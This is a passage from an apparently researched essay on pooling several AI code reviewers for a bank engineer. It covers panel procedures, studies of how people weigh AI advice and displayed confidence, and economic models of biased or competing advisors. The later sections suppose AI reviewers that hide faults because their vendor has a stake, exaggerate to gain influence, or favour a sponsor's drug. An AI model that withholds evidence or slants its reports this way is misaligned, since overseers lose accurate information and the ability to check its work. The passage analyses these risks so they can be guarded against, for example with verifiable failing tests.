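2. The advisors exchange their findings, along with one reason why the leading verdict might be wrong, but not their probabilities. A supervisor with access to the code tests any disputed facts and sends everyone the results.
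3. Each advisor privately states a new probability, and the engineer pools the new figures with a formula.

Withholding the probabilities in the second step makes it harder for advisors to copy a verdict without considering the evidence. Schneider and Schramm's groups saw each other's forecasts, so their small gain does not show how well an exchange without probabilities works. One exchange is a reasonable default, since later rounds have added little. If the advisors are copies of one model and have all read the same files, the engineer can skip the exchange and average their answers.

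The answers given after the exchange need their own correction. By then all five advisors have the same findings, so a multiplier fitted to the private answers would make the panel overconfident.

The saved answers also let the engineer check whether the exchange is worth its cost. They can compare the pooled first answers, the pooled second answers, and a pool of extra independent answers that costs as much as the exchange, all on past changes. If an advisor starts at 95% and drops to 10% after reading the other reviews, the engineer can look up which finding changed its answer and whether anyone checked that finding.

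## Presenting several advisors to a human decision-maker

After this procedure, the engineer has a pooled probability and five written reviews, and still has to approve or reject the change. An engineer who reads the reviews before deciding combines the advice a second time, by judgment. Unlike a formula, people give their own view too much weight, pick one advisor to believe when they could average, and treat agreement as proof.

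### How people weigh advice

*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) analysed ten data sets containing more than 41,000 human decisions, on tasks such as diagnosing skin lesions, spotting deepfakes and predicting rearrests. The AI was right 77% of the time. When it contradicted people, they usually kept their first answer, switching to the AI's in 34% of cases where it was right and 20% where it was wrong.

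The loss can be large when the advice is much more accurate than the person's own judgment. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants answered 37.0% of questions correctly on their own and 49.8% after seeing the answers of an AI that the researchers described as about 76% accurate. Copying the AI every time should have brought them close to 76%. Explanations of the AI's answers then made participants more confident but no more accurate.

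Suppose the engineer's own estimates have an error variance of 0.09, the same as one member of the varied panel, while the panel's average has a variance of 0.025. If the engineer's errors are unrelated to the panel's, the best weighted average gives the engineer's view a weight of 22% and has a variance of 0.020. An engineer who gives their own view a weight of 70% ends up with a variance of 0.046, which is worse than using the panel's average alone.

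Relying on a favourite advisor also reduces accuracy. Reviewing earlier research in *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) note that people prefer to evaluate opinions and select among them, which rarely beats a simple average. An engineer who relies on one member of the varied panel gets that member's error variance of 0.09 and loses the error cancellation that comes from averaging in the other four. The engineer may also choose poorly. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) cites evidence that perceived similarity between advisor and recipient can affect whether people take advice. An advisor who thinks like the engineer is the most likely to repeat the engineer's mistakes.

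Berger and colleagues suggest having a person and an AI each judge the case without seeing the other's answer. If they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person who has seen neither answer decides. In all ten data sets, this procedure was more accurate than showing people the AI's advice, by an average of 4.5 percentage points.

Most of the gain came from disagreements. Out of 100 cases, the AI correctly contradicted the first person in about 21 and wrongly in about 13. People who saw the advice were right in about 18 of those 34 cases. The independent second person was right in about 21, but so was the AI. The second person was also worse at catching the AI's mistakes, rejecting 47% of its wrong answers, compared with 80% for people who saw the advice. A bank that worries mainly about faults its AI reviewers miss might therefore prefer the stubborn engineer. The procedure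 also needs a second person in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the task.

### Panels of one, three and five

Berger and colleagues studied one AI advisor at a time, while Tsuchiya and Baba tested panels of advisors. They recruited 348 people through a Japanese crowdsourcing site and asked each to make 50 yes-or-no predictions of one kind: whether an American earned more than $50,000 a year, whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, or whether someone at a speed-dating event would want to meet their partner again. Participants gave a first answer, read each advisor's advice in turn, and then gave a final answer. In the main experiment, 260 people received advice from one, three or five advisors.

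Each advisor was a decision tree, not a language model. A decision tree is a simple program that sorts cases by applying a series of tests to their features. GPT-4o turned the three features that most influenced each verdict into a short written explanation. Tsuchiya and Baba used only trees that were right on exactly 35 of the 50 cases, so every advisor was 70% accurate. Participants' first answers were right 64% of the time.

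People were more accurate with three advisors than with one on two of the three tasks. Average final accuracy on income rose from 70.6% with one advisor to 73.7% with three, and median accuracy on dating rose from 64% to 68%. Panel size made no significant difference to predictions of reoffending. Five advisors did not improve accuracy significantly over one on any task, though the improvement on dating was close to significant (p = 0.064).

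This is weak evidence that three advisors are better than five. Each group had only about 30 people, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit from the larger panel. The trees had also learned from the same 500 cases, so the fourth and fifth may have added little new information. In that case, a formula would have gained little from them either.

How the advisors' votes split affected people more than the number of advisors did. The table shows how often participants who had disagreed with the panel's majority switched to its answer.

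| Votes | Income | Reoffending | Dating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 to 0 | 84% | 56% | 63% |
| 2 to 1 | 44% | 28% | 35% |
| 5 to 0 | 88% | 67% | 65% |
| 4 to 1 | 74% | 38% | 42% |
| 3 to 2 | 30% | 21% | 28% |

Participants often followed a unanimous panel even when it was wrong. When three advisors agreed on a wrong answer, participants who had started with the right one kept it only 21% of the time on income, 42% on reoffending and 32% on dating. When one of the three dissented, they kept it 60%, 75% and 65% of the time, respectively.

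A single dissent relieves the pressure to conform, as Tsuchiya and Baba conclude, but it also made people ignore good advice. Participants who started with a wrong answer adopted a correct unanimous verdict from three advisors 90%, 54% and 59% of the time on the three tasks, but a correct two-to-one verdict only 46%, 31% and 37% of the time. Overall, participants who initially disagreed with the majority ended up right slightly less often when one advisor dissented. In the five-advisor panels, a single dissent significantly reduced switching on the reoffending and dating tasks but not on the income task.

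Participants' final answers were more accurate than their first answers on all three tasks even when the panel split two-to-one or four-to-one. After a three-to-two split, accuracy did not change significantly on any task. Participants also became less confident after three-to-two splits on the income and reoffending tasks, and some wrote that disagreement had confused them.

In a second experiment, 88 people saw three advisors with human faces, names and a conversational tone. The participants' accuracy and reliance on the advice did not differ significantly from those of people who had seen the same kind of advice without these features.

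### Agreement that proves nothing

Participants in that study had good reason to trust unanimous panels, because the panels were usually right when they agreed. The researchers also did not control which cases divided the trees, and those cases are likely to be harder for people too. To test whether people respond to agreement itself, an experimenter has to make agreement uninformative.

Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, asked 240 people to judge whether used cars were overpriced. GPT-5.1 assessed each car three times, from the photographs alone, from the specifications alone, and from both together. Everyone saw the combined verdict, and half also saw the two separate ones. The researchers chose the cars so that the combined verdict was right 75% of the time whether or not the separate verdicts agreed.

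| | Combined verdict only | Separate verdicts shown |
|---|---|---|
| **Separate verdicts agree** | | |
| Followed the AI when it was right | 70.8% | 80.0% |
| Rejected the AI when it was wrong | 37.5% | 25.0% |
| **Separate verdicts disagree** | | |
| Followed the AI when it was right | 68.8% | 69.4% |
| Rejected the AI when it was wrong | 46.2% | 46.7% |

When people saw that the AI's separate verdicts agreed, they followed the AI more often, whether it was right or wrong. Seeing the verdicts disagree had almost no effect. The verdicts all came from the same model, so their agreement was weak evidence that they were correct.

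These results differ from Tsuchiya and Baba's, where a dissent made people keep their own answers. One possible reason is that Mishra and colleagues always displayed a combined verdict, which may have seemed to settle the disagreement. Their participants also received no feedback, so they could not learn whether disagreement was a useful warning. The figures for wrong advice are less certain than the others because they come from only eight cars in each half of the table.

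Adding explanations to the separate verdicts produced the highest overall accuracy, 66.9%, but this was still below the AI's 75%. Across the whole experiment, participants rejected the AI's verdict in 30.5% of judgments, and about two-thirds of those rejections were wrong.

### Why a good panel often looks divided

If people lose confidence when a panel splits, it matters how often good panels split. Condorcet's theorem covers only how often the majority is right. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, also calculate how often someone shown the votes will see a divided panel, which they define as one with at least two votes on each side.

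If a panel has 14 advisors who are each right 70% of the time and make unrelated errors, it avoids a visible split only when at least 13 of them agree. All 14 are right with probability 0.7¹⁴, or 0.68%, and exactly 13 are right with probability 14 × 0.7¹³ × 0.3, or 4.07%. The chance that 13 or more are wrong is negligible. The panel is visibly divided in about 95.3% of cases, while its majority is right in 93.8% (counting ties as half right). With 13 advisors, the majority is still right slightly more often than the panel is visibly divided.

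Sasahara and colleagues prove that, given enough advisors, this reversal always happens if the advisors are less than 80% accurate, and that it never happens if they are at least 80% accurate. At 60% accuracy it takes six advisors, and at 75% it takes 32. Each extra advisor multiplies the chance of near-unanimity by roughly p, the advisors' accuracy, and the chance of a wrong majority by roughly 2√(p(1 − p)). At 70% accuracy these factors are 0.70 and 0.92, so near-unanimity becomes unlikely faster than a wrong majority does. The factors are equal when p² = 4p(1 − p), which gives the threshold of p = 0.8.

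Even excellent panels are often split. If 20 independent advisors are each 90% accurate, the majority is right more than 99.999% of the time, yet at least two advisors dissent in 61% of cases. An engineer who takes every split as a sign of trouble will often distrust a panel whose majority is almost always right.

The size of the majority is more informative than the fact that the advisors split. If the advisors are independent, each is right with probability p, and both answers are equally likely beforehand, the odds that the majority is right are p/(1 − p) raised to the power of its lead in votes. An eight-to-six majority leads by two, so at 70% accuracy it is right 84.5% of the time. For five such advisors, the possible votes compare as follows.

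| Votes | How often this happens | How often the majority is right |
|---|---|---|
| 5 to 0 | 17% | 99% |
| 4 to 1 | 39% | 93% |
| 3 to 2 | 44% | 70% |

A three-to-two majority is no more reliable than one advisor alone. Tsuchiya and Baba attribute the lack of improvement after three-to-two splits to hesitation and confusion, but part of the reason may also be that those majorities provided little useful information. Participants who gave these majorities less weight were not necessarily making a mistake.

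The top row is too optimistic for advisors who share errors, as Kohli's nine judges did. Sasahara and colleagues simulated 14 advisors and found that strongly correlated errors reduced visible splits from 95% of cases to 63% and raised the chance that all 14 were wrong from about one in 20 million to about 1.5%. A panel that seldom disagrees may therefore look more trustworthy than an independent one but be less reliable.

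These figures also depend on the assumption that all questions are equally hard, which was not true of the earlier mix of ordinary and deceptive changes. If the panel's record is long enough, the engineer should therefore use it to estimate how reliable each kind of split is.

### Should the display overstate confidence?

A formula can correct an exaggerated probability, but a person who discounts advice might judge the risk more accurately when shown one. Suppose the engineer has no view about whether a change contains a fault, and a calibrated panel puts the chance at 80%. If the engineer moves only halfway toward the panel, measured in log odds, they end up at 67%. If the screen had displayed 94%, they would have ended up at 80%.

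Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022), in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, tested this idea before language models became common advisors. Participants dated paintings, recognised cities from photographs, detected sarcasm and guessed incomes from census data. They answered on a sliding scale, saw the advice on the same scale, and could then change their answer. The "AI" advice was the average answer of earlier participants, which was roughly calibrated and about 80% accurate.

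People adjusted their answers only about half the time. The researchers trained one small neural network to predict whether a person would adjust their answer and another to predict by how much. They then changed the confidence displayed with the advice by multiplying its log odds by one constant and adding another, and searched for the constants that would give the best final answers. The best constants made the advice look more confident than it was.

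New participants in the United States gave more accurate final answers with the exaggerated display on nearly all the tasks. In a follow-up in the United Kingdom, the exaggerated display raised final accuracy by 8.5 percentage points on paintings and 1.7 points on cities. The benefit was greater on the two tasks where the advice was about 90% accurate than on the two where it was 78% accurate, which we would expect if exaggeration works by making people follow advice more.

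Doubling the log odds of an advisor's estimate backfires when people already give advice enough weight. If the evidence supports 80%, an engineer who takes the adjusted figure at face value ends up at 94%. The harm is greater when the decision depends on a threshold. Under the bank's 10% limit for refund code, a calibrated estimate of 20% should stop the change, but the adjustment lowers it to 6% and the engineer approves the change. Vodrahalli and colleagues also describe simple cases in which advice should look less confident than it is, because people would otherwise follow it too readily. Advice from a unanimous panel may be one of these cases.

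The result also warrants caution because the participants were not experts, the advice was generally more accurate than they were, and nobody used it long enough to discover the exaggeration. An engineer who notices that changes displayed as 94% likely to be faulty are faulty only 80% of the time may start discounting everything on the screen. Vodrahalli and colleagues acknowledge that their display can mislead people and do not recommend it for practical use.

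Later research supports the idea that calibration alone does not determine what people do. In *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?*, Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2025) had people decide whether to cancel outdoor plans or approve loans after seeing a model's probability. Calibrating the model did not by itself make their decisions follow its predictions more closely. An additional correction did, although people reported no more trust in the model.

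That correction comes from prospect theory, a psychological account of choice in which people treat high probabilities as lower than they are and low ones as higher. Nizri and colleagues therefore display more extreme figures. With their setting, their approximate formula turns a calibrated 80% into 94% and a calibrated 90% into more than 99%. In the second case, a reviewer that appears more than 99% sure would be wrong one time in ten. The correction also aims to make decisions agree more closely with predictions, which is a different goal from making better decisions.

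Exaggerating an AI's confidence may also make people overconfident. According to *As Confidence Aligns* (2025), people's confidence in their own answers moves toward the confidence an AI displays. This can help people who start out more confident than the AI and more confident than their own record justifies. But an inflated figure could make an engineer too sure of a judgment that the panel never examined.

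### One-sided advice and the search for confirmation

People who overweight their own opinions can still be swayed by a slanted advisor. In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2025) assigned participants to talk with a liberal, conservative or neutral language model without telling them which. Participants gave opinions on political topics and, acting as mayor, divided a budget among public safety, education, veterans and welfare, according to an earlier version of the paper, *Biased AI can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2024).

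People who talked with a partisan model were significantly more likely to adopt opinions and make decisions that matched its slant, even when its politics were the opposite of their own. Those who knew more about AI seemed slightly less affected, but the link was weak.

These participants held free conversations, whereas Berger and colleagues' participants received a verdict or a probability, which may be easier to dismiss than an argument. If an engineer can chat with a reviewer about the refund code, a reviewer with a consistent slant, such as a tendency to treat new code as safe, could shift the engineer's view without stating a figure that looks wrong. Each participant talked with only one model, so the experiment does not show whether a second model with the opposite slant would cancel the effect.

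Checking advice is a weak defence when people look for confirmation. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, gave 106 freelancers 48 difficult questions about contract law, evidence law, surgery and the constructed language Lojban. For each question, participants stated a probability, saw an answer from GPT-4, whose answers were right 75% of the time, and stated a new probability. They then researched the question online for about 20 minutes and gave a final probability.

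Participants' research increased their confidence in GPT-4's answer, even when that answer was wrong. Several explained that they took finding nothing to contradict the AI as support for its answer. The increase was smaller for wrong answers than for right ones, so the research helped them somewhat to tell the two apart, but their final answers were right only about 74% of the time, no better than if they had accepted every answer from GPT-4.

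Half the participants also received research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer, but the questions did not help. Domain experts who examined the questions for GPT-4's wrong answers judged that only 39% would lead a non-expert toward the truth. For the same reason, an engineer should be wary of letting a reviewer decide how to test its own review.

Recchia and colleagues also re-examined an earlier study in which people working with a language model had done better than either people or the model alone. On factual questions, longer conversations with the model were associated with lower accuracy. They suggest that many participants gave their own answer when they knew it and otherwise deferred to the model. This is a sensible way to score well, but it catches no errors on questions the person cannot already answer, and those questions become more common as models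 improve.

GPT-4 is now old, and the participants lacked expertise in the subjects. An engineer who can run the refund code is in a better position than they were, because a failing test shows that a wrong review is wrong even if the engineer wasn't looking for a mistake. It is still wise to choose the tests before reading the panel's verdict.

### What to put on the screen

The engineer should record an independent judgment before the advice appears. Participants in Recchia and colleagues' study stated a probability first and still drifted toward the AI's mistakes. But recording a judgment first preserves a view that the advice has not influenced, which the bank can use in a procedure like Berger and colleagues'.

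The number of advisors to consult is a separate choice from the number to display. A formula can pool five or fifteen probabilities, but a person would probably get confused reading that many reviews, so three is a reasonable number to show in full until the bank has tested others. If the panel is larger, the screen can display the pooled probability and the vote, with the remaining reviews available on request.

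Showing the decision-maker how confident an AI advisor is usually helps. In *Engaging with AI* (2025), displaying the AI's confidence helped people follow its advice more when it was right and less when it was wrong. The figure shown should be the recalibrated one, since an exaggerated figure helps only people who discount it by the right amount. If a bank's engineers discount a calibrated figure, the bank can show the panel's track record beside it, which corrects the weight they give the figure without misstating the risk.

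The record should also help the engineer interpret a split. An engineer who sees only "four reviewers to one" has to guess whether to worry. Adding "the majority was right in 93% of past votes like this" would help them judge how cautious to be. The record should include the same kind of information when reviewers agree, because people overrate agreement when they interpret it on their own. Mishra and colleagues suggest displaying separate verdicts only when they conflict. That would keep agreement from raising the engineer's confidence too much, although an engineer who learned the rule could infer agreement from the missing verdicts.

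A minority view should come with its evidence. Mishra and colleagues' explanations each made the case for one verdict, and the researchers propose explaining the conflict itself. Sasahara and colleagues advise keeping a minority warning visible whenever it points to a serious risk, even if the system also presents a single reconciled answer. For the varied panel, whose recalibrated figures average 32%, the screen might contain three lines:

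- The panel puts the chance of a serious fault at 32%. About a third of past changes with similar figures were faulty.
- Four reviewers found no serious fault in the refund code.
- One reviewer found that a refund can go out twice if the first attempt times out. The attached test reproduces this.

The third line gives the engineer something to check, which a 95% figure alone would not. It also makes the objection harder to dismiss just because most of the advisors disagree with it.

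None of these experiments tested this display on engineers reviewing code, so the bank should compare it with simpler ones. For each past change with a known outcome, it needs the engineer's first judgment, the panel's figure and the final decision. It can then count how often engineers were right to overrule the panel and how often they were wrong. If most of these decisions to overrule were mistakes, as they were with the used cars, the bank should require a specific finding before anyone overrules the panel. If most were correct, the engineers have information that the panel lacks, and the bank should add it to the material the advisors receive.

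## Advisors that argue a side or have a stake

The engineer's reviewers have so far made only honest mistakes, but an advisor with a side to defend also chooses what to look for and what to leave out. The company that sells the bank its coding agent may also sell it a reviewer, and the company would lose business if that reviewer kept rejecting the agent's changes. The engineer can also assign a side by telling one reviewer to argue against every change. Even if recalibration can correct an advisor's exaggerated probabilities, the engineer still won't have the evidence the advisor withheld.

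Economists have spent decades studying advisors who argue a side or have a stake in the outcome. Their results often favour some disagreement, but depend on assumptions about people that may not hold for AI systems.

### Why a different opinion can make an advisor work harder

In Che and Kartik's model, an advisor whose prior differs from the decision-maker's has more reason to look for evidence and more reason to hide some of it. Suppose the engineer must decide how many hours of testing the refund code needs. The engineer expects the right number to be 10 and the advisor expects 16. Both want the right number and measure a mistake by the square of the error. Each thinks the right number could easily be 6 hours away from their own estimate, a variance of 36.

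If the advisor finds evidence and discloses it, the engineer and the advisor both move their estimates two-thirds of the way toward the number the evidence indicates. Evidence for 13 hours would move the engineer from 10 hours to 12 and the advisor from 16 to 14, shrinking their disagreement from 6 hours to 2.

Without evidence, the engineer chooses 10 hours. The advisor expects this to cause a squared error of 72, made up of 36 from uncertainty and 6² from what the advisor sees as the engineer's wrong starting point. With evidence, the remaining uncertainty is 12 and the disagreement adds 2², for a total of 16. Finding evidence is therefore worth 56 to this advisor. A like-minded advisor would gain only 24, from the reduction in uncertainty. In general, the gain is

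ρσ² + μ² − (1 − ρ)²μ²

where σ² is the variance of the truth, μ is the difference of opinion and ρ is the weight that the evidence deserves. The terms in μ measure the motive to persuade.

The advisor will still hide mildly unwelcome evidence, though it will disclose the most unwelcome. Suppose the engineer would choose 10 hours if the advisor said nothing, and the advisor finds evidence that would lower that choice to 8. The advisor would then consider 10 the right number, so it says nothing. If the evidence would instead lower the engineer's choice to 4, the advisor would prefer 6. Because 6 is closer to 4 than to 10, the advisor discloses the evidence.

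An engineer who understands this treats the advisor's silence as a sign that it is hiding evidence for less testing. If the engineer expects the advisor to find evidence about two times in three, the right response to silence in this example is about 9 hours of testing. That response makes silence worse for the advisor and raises the value of finding and disclosing evidence from 56 to 69.

The engineer gains from the extra effort and loses from the hidden evidence. When the difference of opinion is small, halving it cuts the gain to about a quarter and the loss to about an eighth. The gain therefore outweighs the loss when the difference is small enough, so the best advisor never agrees with the engineer completely. Che and Kartik also calculate that the best difference can be larger when the evidence is more precise.

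A financial stake does not motivate an advisor in the same way. Suppose an advisor also expects 10 hours to be right but works for a testing firm, and so wants the engineer to choose 6 hours more than the right number. This advisor has no reason to expect evidence to raise the engineer's estimate. If the findings are public, evidence is worth 24 to the advisor, the same as to one with no stake. If the findings are private, the advisor works harder to find evidence, because having none to show would look suspicious, but also hides more of what it finds. In one of Che and Kartik's numerical examples, a small stake made the decision-maker worse off and only a large one helped.

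A stake can be useful when it opposes the advisor's opinion. An advisor who expects 16 hours but wants 2 fewer than the truth would agree exactly with the engineer after the evidence arrived. This advisor would disclose everything and still value evidence at 40.

A 2007 draft of the paper also contains an argument for overconfidence. Suppose the advisor shares the engineer's estimate of 10 hours but believes that any evidence it finds is perfectly accurate. In the example, this raises the value of evidence from 24 to 32. The advisor discloses everything because it thinks the engineer reacts too little to evidence. The engineer benefits from the advisor's extra work by examining the evidence directly and giving it the weight it deserves. An engineer who simply accepted the advisor's conclusion would become overconfident too. The benefit of disagreement also disappears if the engineer lets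 the advisor decide, because the advisor then has nobody to persuade.

An AI reviewer may not meet several of these assumptions. The model assumes that effort is a burden to the advisor, but the bank pays for a reviewer's computation and can buy a longer search by raising the budget. Training may leave a reviewer with a habit of stopping early, which would act like such a burden, but disagreement might not change that habit. A reviewer told to write as if it expected 16 hours could produce a suitable argument without searching any harder. The engineer can test this by counting how many checks the reviewer runs with and without the instruction.

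The evidence must also be something the overseer can verify, such as a failing test rather than a paragraph of concerns about the code. Che and Kartik doubt that disagreement would motivate an advisor who could not even prove that it had found something.

### When a contrarian is best

If an advisor will have a stake anyway, the engineer can at least choose which decision the stake favours. *When Is a Contrarian Adviser Optimal?* (Evans and Reiche, 2023) compares two kinds of biased expert. A contrarian is biased against the decision that the decision-maker would make without advice, and a conformist is biased towards it. An engineer who normally approves changes would get a contrarian by choosing a reviewer that gains from rejections.

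The answer depends on what the expert can learn and whether anyone can check it.

| Situation | Better expert |
|---|---|
| The expert knows everything or can get detailed information cheaply, and most cases lie near the middle of a symmetric range | Conformist |
| The same, but cases cluster around two separate values | Contrarian |
| The expert can get only coarse information | Contrarian, who gathers more on average |
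| The decision-maker can verify the information | Contrarian, who has less reason to hide unfavourable evidence |

The last row is the most useful for code review. If the engineer will approve a change by default, a reviewer that wants it approved can keep quiet about a fault. A reviewer that wants it rejected gains little by hiding signs that the code is sound, and has to show the engineer a fault they can reproduce.

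AI advisors may not fit the assumption that information is coarse. A model that can easily run thousands of tests is closer to the first two rows, where the answer depends on how the cases are distributed. An engineer has a good reason to choose a contrarian if they can verify the tests, but may not if they receive only a written opinion.

### Paying for both sides

The engineer could instead hire an advocate for each side. Dewatripont and Tirole study advocates who can hide evidence against their cause but cannot forge evidence. Their argument for using two advocates is partly about pay, as a simplified case shows.

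Suppose looking for evidence on one side costs an investigator £100 and succeeds 30% of the time. The engineer approves or rejects the change if evidence turns up on only one side, and postpones the decision otherwise. The bank can base investigators' rewards only on the decision.

If one investigator earns a reward whenever the engineer reaches a decision, searching one side earns it 30% of the time. Searching both sides earns it 42% of the time, because the engineer postpones the decision when there is evidence on both sides. The second search adds only 12 percentage points, so the reward must be at least £833 to justify that search's £100 cost. The bank then expects to pay £350 for £200 of work. An investigator who finds evidence on both sides also has a reason to hide the evidence for one of them.

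With two advocates, each earns a reward only if the engineer decides for their side. Each wins 21% of the time, so a reward of £476 is enough and the expected total payment is £200. If one advocate hides something, the other has a reason to find it.

Most of this saving disappears if the bank can pay for evidence directly. It could offer £333 for each verified finding, which would give one investigator a reason to look for evidence on both sides. *Partisan Advocates* extends the analysis to contracts in which pay depends on the information provided as well as the decision, and still finds that partisan agents are cheaper to hire than impartial ones, especially when they act as advocates.

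The engineer can ask one language model reviewer for evidence both for and against approval, without paying it a bonus to search the second side. A developer can also reward verified faults during training. Two advocates may still help if a single reviewer settles on a verdict early and then neglects the other side. Whether that happens depends on the model, and the engineer can test it on past changes by comparing one reviewer that searches both sides with two advocates on the same budget.

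### When adding an advisor makes another less honest

A second advisor can do harm when claims are hard to verify, as many useful ones are. *The Choice of Political Advisors* (Migrow, Park and Squintani, 2025) studies a leader who can consult a politically close but less informed advisor, a better informed but more biased one, or both. The advisors can lie freely, which economists call cheap talk.

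Suppose the engineer wants to estimate the share of refunds that the new code mishandles, and at first considers every share from 0 to 100% equally likely. The engineer tries one refund at random, and each advisor privately tries another and reports whether it failed. After k trials with f failures, the best estimate is (f + 1)/(k + 2), so changing one report moves the estimate by 1/(k + 2).

One advisor wants the engineer's estimate to be 11 percentage points too high. If the engineer consults only this advisor, there are two trials, and a false report of failure would raise the estimate by 25 points. That is 14 points above the advisor's target, while an honest report leaves the estimate only 11 points below it, so the advisor tells the truth.

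If the engineer adds a second advisor who is honest and equally informed, there are three trials, and a false report from the first advisor now raises the estimate by only 20 points. That overshoots the first advisor's target by 9 points, so lying becomes worthwhile and its reports become useless.

This produces an odd pattern. If the aligned advisor's bias is small and advice is cheap, the leader's best choice changes as the better-informed advisor becomes more biased:

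| Bias of the better-informed advisor | Whom to consult |
|---|---|
| Small | Both advisors |
| Moderate | Only the better-informed advisor |
| Large | Only the aligned advisor |

When the informed advisor is moderately biased, the leader drops the aligned advisor to keep the informed one honest. Migrow and colleagues find the same pattern when the aligned advisor is just as accurate but often repeats what the leader already knows. If the leader is unsure of the informed advisor's bias and comes to think that this advisor is probably aligned too, consulting both may become worthwhile.

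The result assumes that advisors know who else the leader is consulting and can work out how much a lie will change the decision. A reviewer that sees only the code and a prompt may be unable to do either. But a developer could tune a reviewer for customers who average five opinions, and that reviewer might gain influence by exaggerating. The engineer can avoid this problem by asking for a specific refund that fails and trying to reproduce the failure, which would expose an invented one.

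Consulting advisors one at a time creates another danger. In a model by Thordal-Le Quement, some experts are unbiased and others want to push the decision as far as possible in one direction, and the decision-maker cannot tell them apart. Biased experts imitate unbiased ones to discourage the decision-maker from consulting anyone else. The decision-maker may therefore end up worse off when there are more experts, or when experts are more trustworthy or easier to consult. The model assumes that the decision-maker cannot commit in advance to how many experts to ask. An engineer can make that commitment by sending every change to all five reviewers at once.

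### When opposed interests cancel

Competition can also make biased advisors more useful. In *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026) ask when a user can do as well with several misaligned advisors as with one that shares the user's goals exactly.

The main example is a doctor who consults AI systems sponsored by drug companies. Each system values the patient's health but also favours its sponsor's drug. In the table, a system adds 0.3 to the value of its sponsor's drug.

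| Drug prescribed | Value to the patient | Value to A's system | Value to B's system | Value to C's system | Average of the three systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| C | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.4 |

Each system favors its sponsor's drug, so none is a good guide by itself. But their average is exactly 0.1 above the patient's value for every drug, so it ranks the drugs correctly. The three biases cancel in the ranking because each drug has one sponsor and every sponsor has a system in the market.

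The general condition uses a utility function, which assigns a number to each combination of an action and a state of the world. If u is the user's utility function and Uᵢ is advisor i's, there must be weights wᵢ, none negative and adding up to 1, and a constant c such that

|w₁U₁ + … + wₖUₖ + c − u| ≤ ε

for every action and every state. Mathematicians call the set of all such weighted averages the convex hull of the advisors' utilities. The number ε measures how far the user's utility is from the nearest point in the hull, apart from a constant. In the table it is zero. If drug A's maker left the market, the best achievable ε would be 0.075.

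The guarantee relies on the advisors being in a Nash equilibrium, where no advisor can gain by changing its own behaviour while the others keep theirs. Suppose the user would learn the best action and take it if any one advisor became fully honest. Then every advisor must like the equilibrium outcome at least as much as the honest one, or it would switch. Any weighted average of the advisors' utilities must therefore also be at least as high in equilibrium as under honesty. Since one such average is within ε of the user's own utility, the equilibrium outcome can be at most 2ε worse for the user than the honest one. In the example, the doctor cannot keep prescribing C when A is better, because A's system would gain by revealing the truth.

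Collina and colleagues prove three versions of this result, which differ in what the user does. All three require the user's utility to be close to the hull.

| What the user does | Further condition | Guarantee in every equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Questions all the advisors and makes the best possible use of their answers | One perfectly aligned advisor could lead the user to the best action that everyone's information supports | Within 2ε of the result with that advisor |
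| Reports honest estimates throughout, then chooses with some randomness, favouring actions that look better | One perfectly aligned advisor could teach the user roughly how good each action is | Within 2ε of the best possible result, less allowances for estimation error and for the randomness |
| Evaluates all the advisors, then uses only the best one for every case | None | Within 2ε of the result with a perfectly aligned advisor |

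The condition in the second row holds when the user's information and the advisors' are substitutes, meaning that each helps less once the other is known. But the proof's bound on the number of conversation rounds is very loose. With two possible actions, the formula gives about 120 trillion rounds to keep the estimation error below 0.1 in 95% of cases, though real conversations might need far fewer.

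The last row is closest to how a bank buys software, since a bank might test several reviewers and then sign a contract with one. The bank needs a varied set of reviewers to choose from, but it doesn't need to use more than one. However, the result assumes that the companies that lose the contract still care what the bank decides, as a drug company cares what a doctor prescribes even when the doctor uses a rival's system.

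### Opposed advisors who ignore each other

Advisors with opposed interests are not enough without competition. Collina and colleagues illustrate this with a judge who receives 2 points for a correct verdict and 1 for a wrong one. Two-thirds of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor wants convictions and the defence lawyer wants acquittals, and their utilities add up exactly to the judge's.

Suppose each lawyer acts as if the other did not exist. The prosecutor reveals nothing, because a judge with no information would convict everyone. The defence lawyer's best plan is to send the same favourable message for every innocent defendant and half the guilty ones. A defendant described by that message is equally likely to be innocent or guilty, and the judge acquits when the odds are even.

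The judge now averages 5/3 points, compared with 2 for always being right. Convicting everyone would also average 5/3, so the two lawyers together do not help the judge. If the lawyers took each other into account, the prosecutor would gain by exposing the guilty defendants whom the defence was shielding.

Today's AI reviewers may be more like the lawyers who ignore each other. Two companies can have opposed interests without either changing its model in response to the other's. An engineer who buys reviewers from rival companies gets the variety the theorem requires, but may not get the competition it also requires.

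### A bias that every advisor shares

The condition fails when all the advisors lean the same way. Suppose the patient could also go without a drug, and that this would be worth 0.55, more than any of the three drugs. Suppose too that every system adds 0.2 to the value it gives any drug, perhaps because they all learned from research funded by drug companies. The three systems' average estimates are now 0.8 for drug A, 0.7 for B, 0.6 for C and 0.55 for no drug.

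No choice of weights removes the shared 0.2, because every system contributes it in full. The constant c can't remove it either, because the bias applies to the drugs but not to the alternative. Competition also doesn't help, because when the doctor is prescribing drug A, all three systems would be worse off if the doctor stopped prescribing, so none has a reason to reveal that the patient needs no drug. Adding drug companies would dilute the preferences for particular drugs but not the shared preference for prescribing.

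Collina and colleagues offer another reason why the condition might hold. If each developer aims for the user's utility and misses at random, many misses will average out. Their formula gives the number of advisors that guarantees this:

k > [ln(2 × actions × states) − ln δ] / (2ε²)

Here δ is the accepted chance of failure. With an ε of 0.1 and a δ of 5%, choosing whether to approve or reject a change that is either faulty or sound requires 254 advisors. Fewer may be enough in practice, but the argument also requires the misses to be independent and centred on the user's utility. Language models share many factual errors, so it is risky to assume that the misses in their values are independent. If every developer trains its reviewers to please the programmers who submit code, adding reviewers moves the average towards what programmers want rather than what the bank wants.

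### Experiments on the condition

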